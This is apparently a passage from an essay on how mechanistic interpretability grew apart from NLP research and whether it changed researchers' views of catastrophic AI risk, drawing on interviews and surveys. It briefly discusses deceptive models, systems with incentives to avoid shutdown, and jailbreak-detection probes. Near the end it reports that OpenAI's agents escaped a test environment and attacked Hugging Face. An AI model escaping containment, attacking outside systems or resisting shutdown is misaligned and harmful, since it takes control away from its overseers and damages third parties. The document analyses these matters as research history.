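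Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted these maps, and a senior colleague told him shortly before he left that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah later wrote that he wanted a term that would make such sceptics give his research a second look. So from the start he meant the label, which doesn't refer to danger, to help convince mainstream researchers that networks could be understood.

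Circuits research was new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it directly continued existing work in NLP, and the newcomers differed from NLP researchers in their culture. They came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, and arguments about existential risk had often drawn them to the work. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know about the new community, and the newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

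This account, from two people who watched it happen, suggests that the papers attracted researchers who were already convinced, but the way they sort researchers partly produces that result. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated alignment community. A group defined this way is bound to include many people who were already worried about AI. An NLP professor who came to fear a catastrophe after reading one of Anthropic's papers would still count as an NLP researcher, so their description of the newcomers would not include her.

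### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic". In the strictest, an explanation must identify parts inside the model and claim that they cause the output. For example, given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its parts locate an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it. Some researchers want to reserve the word for explanations that trace the whole path from input to output, which would exclude this example. Other uses are much looser, and the table applies each of them to two invented pieces of research.

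| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | An NLP professor switches off parts of a model to see which ones its grammar depends on | An alignment researcher lists the words that activate a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explanations of how internal parts cause the output | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes |
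| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

Only the narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" helps predict what a researcher believes about catastrophe, because it classifies people by their background. The professor in the table could truthfully call her work mechanistic without ever having thought about AI risk.

Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how much the label already depended on who did the work instead of which methods they used. He avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. But he did not count the paper he credited with introducing it, in which academics used the technique to edit facts stored in a model.

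### The quarrel over citations

In 2023 the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. Nanda wrote that year that he was putting a good deal of effort into rewriting a paper to suit academic interests and language, hoping to make academics more aware of the field. Some NLP researchers who read the new work were annoyed. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called one paper on interpreting and controlling language models important but complained that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years.

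The complaint about probing had some substance. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, for instance to predict whether a word is a noun. It can succeed even if the network hasn't learned to represent nouns. NLP researchers had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained network. If a probe identifies nouns with 90% accuracy in a trained network and 91% in a randomised one, the probe has learned to recognise nouns by itself, and its accuracy is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Anyone who builds a probe for deception also needs to test it on a randomised network, and a researcher who had never read the older papers might not think to do so.

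The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint are about credit for earlier work, and none concerns whether AI is dangerous. Belinkov had even mentioned with approval the paper's aim of making language models fairer and safer. Researchers could object to missing citations whatever they thought about extinction, so the quarrel isn't evidence that NLP researchers had considered and rejected the safety argument. It does show that by 2023 some of them were reading interpretability research from outside their community closely enough to recognise their own ideas in it.

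Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made much the same complaint early that year. He had co-written a survey of interpretability methods with 21 subsections. Work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four, and only one was about circuits. Yet he often heard people in that community advise junior researchers not to spend much time on the literature. He warned that this would make the community insular and lead it to repeat old work under new names.

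Casper's main example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied a closely related problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper had already used the word "superposition" for the way a network stores the several meanings of one word. He acknowledged that Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly. Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes a similar point about brain research in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He notes that neuroscientists have long known of neurons that respond to unrelated things, which they call mixed selectivity, but he doubts that knowing this would have saved interpretability researchers a huge amount of time. He is also surprised that so few neuroscientists, whom Olah had hoped to recruit, have started to study large neural networks,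 given how similar the methods are.

### Did isolation limit the chance to persuade?

Isolation limited who saw the argument. Sam Bowman, then an NLP researcher at New York University, wrote a position paper in 2021 to introduce his colleagues to concerns about AI risk. From a few discussions at ACL conferences, he had the impression that "a pretty large majority of active researchers" did not know the arguments, or at least did not know that they were connected to language models. This was only his impression, but it fits with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of a community that met elsewhere. If most NLP researchers never saw the forum posts, the absence of converts among them before mid-2023 is little evidence that the posts were unpersuasive.

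The missing citations may also have made the newcomers less credible. A researcher who sees a paper present as new what her own group published five years earlier has a reason to trust its other claims less, including those about deceptive AI. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it, and she might equally conclude that the paper is right about the danger even though it overlooked earlier work.

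It is less clear that better scholarship would have spread the fear of catastrophe. Casper thought detecting deception was almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which academics already worked on. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data. If the newcomers had described their research in those terms, more academics would have recognised it and perhaps joined in. But those academics, like many robustness researchers, would have been thinking about a human attacker.

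One reader of Casper's post thought comparing deception to a trojan left out what is distinctive about deception. A model with a trojan behaves very differently when it meets a certain cue. Whether a model is being deceptive depends more on the reasoning behind its behaviour, which may look ordinary from outside. If this is right, describing deception as a kind of trojan would have removed the idea that an academic needed to consider to change her mind.

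### Why academics took up the word

Under the heading "We are all mechanistic now", Saphra and Wiegreffe give three reasons why language researchers adopted the label: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. There is some evidence for each. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most. He reported that they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability, though he was not sure why. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for the research. The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities, where members discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals.

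If this explanation is right, these researchers adopted the mechanistic label without believing in catastrophic risk. Nanda wrote in 2024 that a number of people who did not seem to identify as effective altruists now used the term for their work, and that he was happy about it. But many people fear AI without identifying with that movement, so his remark is only rough evidence of what these people believed.

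Saphra and Wiegreffe infer their colleagues' motives from the incentives, in a joking tone, and quote no academic who says she adopted the word for money or students. They also report a more neutral motive: many NLP researchers used the term to signal that they were joining the conversation the newcomers had started. Some may have found the term accurate. Academics who had spent years switching off parts of a model to see what changed were doing mechanistic research in the strictest sense before they heard the term. They could use it without changing their research or their views on AI risk.

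It is also uncertain how many academics adopted the word. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review published a year after the essay, gives a similar history of the two communities but says the term has not been broadly adopted in academia. Neither the essay nor the review supports its claim with a count. Both claims could be true if the label caught on among NLP researchers who wanted to reach the newcomers, but not among academics who work on explaining AI systems in general.

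Adopting the label could still lead researchers to be persuaded of catastrophic risk later, by colleagues, as in the honeypot argument. A professor may find that several of her new students fear advanced AI, and she will spend years meeting with them. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not report any such conversions, but they were explaining a change of vocabulary and had no special reason to look for them.

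### What some academics have said about risk

An established academic saying that interpretability research had made her take catastrophic risk seriously would be the best evidence against the view that academics adopted the mechanistic label without believing in that risk. Several academics have written publicly about AI risk, and their statements differ considerably.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability group at Northeastern University, has used the strongest language about losing control of AI. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* describes large-scale AI as "designed to surpass the boundaries of human understanding and control" and calls this a historic challenge. The group wants society to invest in understanding AI, in the technical means to fix it when it goes wrong, and in a culture where people expect to have power over it. The page doesn't mention extinction. Its examples are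 models trained to fool human perception and shape behaviour, and models that reason in ways new to human history. These could worry someone who expects serious disruption but no catastrophe.

Bau has also argued for interpretability on other grounds. His talk *Resilience and Interpretability* (Bau, 2024), hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI, began with the night a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and left him stranded in Zurich. The story is about depending on technology that few people understand, and it involves no AI with goals of its own. In recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Bau and his co-authors argued that the United States lagged behind foreign competitors because American companies blocked the access that interpretability research requires, and they asked for sustained federal funding. Like the robustness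 researchers with their grants, Bau could offer different audiences different reasons for the same research. He may well take catastrophic risk seriously, but he doesn't say in any of these places that his view has changed or that something he found inside a network changed it.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, has helped develop a theory of when a simple account of a network's computation is faithful to the network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, responds to six kinds of scepticism about the field. Potts largely accepted the one he called the hardest-hitting, that interpretability was not helping with AI safety. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later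 training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit that caused the flattery or seen any warning in the model's internals.

Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk posed by a model, he would rely mainly on huge amounts of adversarial testing in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. He was optimistic that interpretability would eventually make AI safer. But one of his four suggestions for recruiting more of his "smartest colleagues" was to "diversify away from AI safety".

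He does not say whether he fears a catastrophe, so his own beliefs can't be classified, but his advice is useful evidence about other academics. He has often had to defend interpretability to colleagues, and he thinks it would attract more of them if it were less closely tied to safety. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness about AI threats was persuading large numbers of mainstream researchers. However, none of the six objections he answers is that the threats are far-fetched. The sceptics he describes doubt that anyone can understand a large network, or that understanding one would lead to better models, so many of them may never have considered the argument about catastrophe.

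Bowman comes closest to the kind of researcher this question is about. He began by studying speech sounds and moved into NLP after seeing early neural networks do interesting things with language, as he recalled in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023). He then helped build large tests of whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another. Neural networks only tied with simpler methods on the earliest test, but better ones appeared within months, and networks eventually came close to what he and his colleagues took to be human accuracy. He also co-wrote a paper for the first BlackboxNLP workshop, one of two papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite on the problem of probes and random representations. He was therefore part of the academic community that was studying language models before the newcomers arrived.

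On an NYU page announcing a new research group, Bowman called the downside risk of language technology "potentially catastrophic" and encouraged others in NLP to take such concerns into account. One reason he gave was the rapid and chaotic progress of very large language models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page, he wrote that companies would probably keep using AI in higher-stakes settings even without conclusive evidence that it was robust, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. By February 2023 he was on sabbatical at Anthropic.

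The papers that name deception cannot have first persuaded this established NLP academic to take catastrophe seriously, because he was already introducing colleagues to AI risk in 2021, the year before Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Earlier interpretability work might have influenced him, but he doesn't mention any in these statements. Like Carlini, he cited models' growing capabilities. He was also concerned about robustness, a word closer to the comparison field's vocabulary than to interpretability's, but one word is too little evidence to credit robustness papers with his change of career.

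### Working together without agreeing

Relations between the two communities have improved. Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit to ACL conferences, and the BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on the divide in 2023. The newcomers still rarely came to these events, according to slides that Saphra and Wiegreffe prepared for the workshop a year later. In the slides, they asked audience members to raise their hands if they identified with NLP interpretability, and then if they identified with the mechanistic community. They could as easily have asked about extinction risk, which would have been more useful here, but they weren't studying that.

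Academics and safety researchers found it easier to collaborate on research than on conferences. In 2024 Bau and Belinkov co-wrote a paper on tracing circuits of features with Samuel Marks, who later led Anthropic's study of a model with a hidden objective. The largest collaboration was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., January 2025). Its 29 authors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, such as Apollo Research, as well as Bau, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University. Casper and Atticus Geiger were also authors. One reader of Casper's post had suspected the safety community of neglecting Geiger's work with Potts.

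These researchers could write a long paper together because they agreed on what remained to be done. The paper describes the field's purpose as reaching concrete scientific and engineering goals, which someone who fears extinction and someone who wants to understand grammar can both accept. According to a disclaimer, the views in the paper are not necessarily those of any individual author. The paper treats accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe as claims that interpretability might help support or refute. An author who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely could agree with this, and might hope the research would support her view.

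Wattenberg's name on the paper therefore doesn't show whether he had been persuaded of catastrophic risk. The same is true of everyone on the list whose views are not known from elsewhere. Such papers bring academics into regular contact with people who fear a catastrophe, which should make persuasion more likely than it was when the newcomers kept to their forums. They also make persuasion less necessary, because an academic can now help with almost any problem in the field without discussing what it is for.

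Saphra and Wiegreffe thought this arrangement might not last. They warned that if the alignment community turned against interpretability, researchers might leave and some of the field's generous funding could disappear, but they didn't say when. By 2026, Barez and colleagues described a field split into pragmatic, ambitious and other approaches, though we can't tell from this split in methods who has left.

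The forecast also offers a possible test of why academics took up the label. If they did so mainly to attract students and grants, they should drop it when those go elsewhere, but continue much the same research under whatever name replaces it.

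## What surveys and interviews show about changed minds

Most machine learning researchers never publish their views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so we can learn little about those views from talks and personal web pages. Surveys and interviews can reach some of them. Vael Gates, who spent much of 2022 asking machine learning researchers about AI risk, came closest to recording whether encountering the subject changed their minds.

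### What researchers liked to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a small pilot study in which about 28 researchers rated eight introductory texts and talks on AI safety. The researchers were chosen at random from people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2021. They scored each item from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows how the items ranked.

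| Author | Text or talk | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | "More Is Different for AI" (introduction and first three posts) | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates | Talk on what researchers think about AI's future | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman | Essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
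| Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Paul Christiano | Talk on current work in alignment | Joint 6th | Not ranked | Joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Joint 6th | Joint 6th | Joint 4th |
| Joe Carlsmith | Talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8th | Joint 6th | 8th |

Steinhardt's posts received an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk received 5.4, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the eight items was an interpretability paper.

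Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and realism instead of speculation, and some disliked the emphasis on existential risk or fear. Field quotes Steinhardt describing a similar divide. In his account, engineers start from problems in existing systems and expect some of them to get worse, while philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems.

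*Scaling Monosemanticity* should do well by these standards, because machine learning researchers wrote it and it reports experiments on a model that people were using. The pilot therefore gives some reason to think that researchers would respond better to interpretability papers than to Carlsmith's talk, but much less reason to think that the papers would make anyone fear a catastrophe.

A reader of the study pointed out that some of the better-liked items put less emphasis on existential risk, while the two most direct ones, by Cotra and Carlsmith, did badly. Steinhardt's posts mainly argue that larger models behave in new and surprising ways, and they mention AI risk only briefly. A researcher could agree with almost everything in them without changing their work. Perhaps participants preferred arguments for AI safety that left out the conclusion they would have rejected.

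Gates's talk does not fit this objection well, because it came second despite discussing alignment and existential risk throughout. It may have done well because it described how roughly 100 of the participants' colleagues had responded to the arguments, including their objections. Participants may also have favoured it because they knew Gates was running the study and paying them, although they seemed willing to criticise the other items.

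Liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Someone could find Carlsmith's talk speculative and irritating and still be worried by it a month later. The agreement score comes closer to measuring belief, but someone can agree that large models are surprising without agreeing that they might kill everyone. Several readers suggested asking participants how much each item had changed their views of existential risk, which would have been far more useful here.

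The order of the items and the names on them may also have affected the scores. Everyone went through the items in the same order, starting with Russell and Bowman, so participants had already seen other arguments when they reached Carlsmith or Cotra. They could see who had written each item. Steinhardt and Russell were professors of computer science, and a researcher might find an argument more insightful and less speculative when it comes from one of them than from a stranger.

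### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates's talk drew on interviews from February and March 2022, which tested persuasion more directly. Gates spoke to 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Each argument ended with "and this is dangerous".

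At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the argument about designers' intentions valid, and 55 called the argument about being shut off valid. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about intentions, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. The doubters thought that researchers would solve such problems during normal development, that testing would catch them, or that people are badly aligned with one another too.

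Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. The researchers had not been selected for an interest in AI safety, and they answered months after the conversation, when there was less pressure to be polite. Their replies are therefore better evidence than the Harvard event that contact with arguments about AI risk can influence ordinary machine learning researchers.

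But the follow-up question didn't cover which beliefs had changed, or in which direction. Of the 47 email respondents who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% (about 21 people) reported a lasting effect. The other 21 who reported one must have been among the remaining 35 respondents, a rate of 60%. Some of these doubters may have come to accept the argument over the summer. Others may have become more certain that it was wrong, or just learned that the field of AI alignment existed, since only 41% of the 97 had heard of it before.

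The answers about work are also hard to interpret. During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in alignment research if, for instance, they had a suitable question to work on. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none had done anything new. All 12 people who had done something new had either said they weren't interested or given no answer. Researchers' stated plans at the end of an hour with an enthusiast were evidently a poor guide to what they would do. Gates was also less likely to ask sceptics about their interest, to avoid annoying them.

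These interviews tested arguments delivered in person, so they cannot show what effect an interpretability paper would have had. They do allow a rough comparison between fields. About six of the eight researchers who described their area as interpretability or explainability accepted the argument about designers' intentions at some point. So did about five of the six whose area was near-term safety, a category that included robustness, privacy and fairness. Fewer than four in ten computer vision researchers did, compared with 58% of everyone who responded.

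With so few people, one changed answer would alter these shares considerably, but they don't suggest that interpretability researchers were more receptive than researchers in the group that included robustness. People in any field who study how models fail may find it easier to imagine a dangerous failure. The interviews took place several months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, so the papers that name deception as a target cannot be the reason the interpretability researchers were receptive.

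Some people who weren't interested in alignment told Gates they would need to see examples of these risks in current systems. A list of features or a goal that researchers had planted would probably not have satisfied them.

### Familiarity and concern

Field based the nine statements in his 2025 survey on the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked on AI safety.

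He asked how well they knew four ideas from the alignment literature. Of those he asked, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23% knew scalable oversight, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, that well. For instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an advanced system reasons to protect itself, the figure was 21%. For coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, it was 8%.

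Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence. But his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Many respondents may therefore have heard the term without learning much about it.

People who knew AI safety ideas were less confident that AI would be easy to control. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about scalable oversight may have made people doubt this, or people who already doubted it may have been more likely to study scalable oversight.

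Some of the gap probably comes from the safety fellows in the sample. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them trusted the off switch. The eight to ten safety researchers had an average score of 1.29 out of 5, which suggests that practically none of them trusted it. If we assume that they all knew the term and remove them, the share who trusted the off switch rises from 15% to roughly a quarter. That is still lower than 41%, but it is based on about 17 people.

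A more basic problem is that none of the four terms comes from interpretability, so someone could have worked on sparse autoencoders for years and still score low on familiarity. Field's results therefore concern familiarity with the alignment literature. Even if the direction of causation were clear, they would not directly show whether interpretability papers persuade people.

Beliefs in Field's survey tended to come in clusters. People who thought of AI as a tool without goals also tended to think that they could turn it off and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. Field suggests that these clusters are stable worldviews, and that this partly explains why his short readings changed so little.

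If he is right, it is hard for an interpretability paper to persuade a sceptic. Even if it convinces her that a model can represent deception internally, she may still think that the model has no goals, that engineers will test it and that somebody can turn it off. Each of these beliefs gives her a reason to treat the finding as a curiosity. One participant complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." An interpretability paper would at least contain evidence, though perhaps not about what the participant doubted.

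### The field's changing estimates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes the answers easier to compare. In September 2026, AI Impacts published another round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives many of the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

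In each round, researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Concern about catastrophe also rose between the last two rounds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

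The doubling looks more dramatic than it is, because people usually give round numbers when asked for a probability. Suppose everyone answers either 5% or 10%. If the share answering 10% rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, although only two people in a hundred have changed their answer and the mean has hardly moved. Something similar may have happened here. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, across three wordings of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the share was already between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods adds that one of the 2023 wordings already had a median of 10%.

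Concern probably rose somewhat between the two rounds, but the cause is hard to identify. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out in that period, and so did many more capable models. The date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people also came five years closer. Crediting interpretability with the rise in concern would require showing why faster progress, which far more researchers would have noticed, was not enough to cause it.

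The earlier rounds also suggest that AI progress mattered. The expected date for powerful AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A survey can't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, and expecting powerful AI sooner is different from expecting it to be dangerous. But in Gates's interviews, people who thought such AI would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument about its dangers. If ChatGPT convinced researchers that powerful AI was coming, it could have made them more open to those arguments without any safety paper.

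Some of the change may also come from different people answering. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Machine learning attracts many new researchers every year, and they may be more worried than established researchers. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

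Portfolio reports the respondents' forecasts, worries and preferences, but no question about what had changed their minds. Their worries give some indication of how prominent deceptive AI is in their thinking. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

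These results are compatible, since a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still think first about fake videos. They suggest that many researchers report a substantial risk of catastrophe when asked for a number but seldom raise the subject themselves. If papers about deceptive models had changed many researchers' minds, one might expect them to mention it more often.

Researchers still disagreed about what to do, despite the higher estimates. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it was, and another 34% preferred it to be slower. The share who preferred a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That survey's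 question was worded differently from AI Impacts' question, so the two results can't be used to measure a change.

### What researchers credit

A few researchers have explained in public how they became concerned. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create modern neural networks and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said at the time that he no longer thought systems more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Large language models had impressed him because they held far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain. He also saw an advantage in digital systems, because thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them almost at once.

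Hinton, a leading mainstream researcher, changed his mind about AI risk because of the abilities of new models and an argument about why digital minds might surpass biological ones. He does not attribute the change to interpretability research.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, has said that he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Progress had been faster than he expected, and he began to worry about the world his children and grandchild would live in. He had come across arguments about AI risk years before but had given them little weight. They seem to have persuaded him only when a product made them feel urgent, so an interpretability paper repeating them in 2022 might have had as little effect on him as the earlier versions.

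Less famous researchers, including Bowman and Carlini, have also pointed to advances in AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI agents to get better at programming and mathematics and eventually develop AI themselves.

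The academics in that study were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may be more worried because they see new models earlier. People who already expected explosive growth may also have been keener to work at those companies. The interviews covered the researchers' forecasts but not how they had arrived at them.

These accounts consistently attribute changed minds to AI capabilities, but they have limits as evidence. Hinton and Bengio were famous long before they spoke out, and their reasons may differ from those of a doctoral student. People explaining themselves to the public also tend to choose causes the public will recognise. Most people have heard of ChatGPT, but a researcher first unsettled by a paper on superposition would have to explain superposition first. Researchers may also remember a famous product launch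 more easily than a paper.

Hinton and Bengio's own warnings have also made others concerned. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A machine learning researcher who read *Scaling Monosemanticity* a year later had probably already heard that two of the founders of her field were frightened. If she then became concerned, even she would find it hard to say how much the paper had contributed.

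### The letter and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is strong evidence of concern among people who build these systems, many of whom would have had professional reasons not to sign. But it shows almost nothing about what caused the concern, because a signature, like an answer to a single survey, only shows a person's position on one day.

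In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which is a possible cause of concern unrelated to interpretability. This incident was more vivid than a feature in a dictionary, and the harm occurred without a researcher turning up a feature's activity. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech news report, says the attack intensified the debate about AI risk. People who became concerned that summer may well have done so because of it, but it can't explain the rise that AI Impacts had already measured in 2024.

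Some employees went further than signing a letter. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand. Evan Hubinger, who had written up Olah's case for interpretability in 2019 and now worked at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was already writing about AI safety in 2019, so the papers Anthropic later published on deception and dangerous features cannot have converted him. Olah had hoped that partly understanding AI systems would make people alarmed about what they still didn't understand. Coxon's complaint resembles that alarm, but it doesn't show how he came to his view.

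Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledged that the speakers were not representative. It had found them through its own contacts, safety teams were over-represented, and most of those who agreed to appear had something to say.

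One of the 12 was Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team. Smartmania reports that he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He was explaining why he stays in the job, and Smartmania doesn't report what first made him worry.

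## The turn to practical tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe forecast that if interpretability stopped looking useful against a catastrophe, people who came to the field for safety would change course and people who came for the science would carry on. Nanda's remark that he would leave his job if his work didn't reduce the risk fits this forecast. Confidence in interpretability's value for safety weakened in 2025, partly because of results from Nanda's team, which allows a rough check of the forecast. The check can't distinguish researchers who became concerned after joining the field from those who were already concerned.

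### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

Anthropic's researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal the features involved in deception. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They tested them on recognising harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training).

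The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity. The rival probe used only a few of the autoencoder's features:

$$\text{linear probe: } w\cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse probe: } \sum_{i\in S} v_i\, f_i(x) + c$$

Here x is the activity inside Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models, fᵢ(x) is again the strength of feature i, and S is a set of k features. Training adjusts the weights w and v and the offsets b and c so that harmful prompts get high scores. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can rely on any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, while a few clean features should capture only what matters, such as danger or violence.

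The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones and then tested them on 3,850 from other collections that used other disguises. Some of these looked dangerous but were harmless, such as those that only asked the model to repeat the text of a harmful request in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues' measure can be read as the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A sparse probe with a single feature could not properly separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar prompts well but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

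The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe too.

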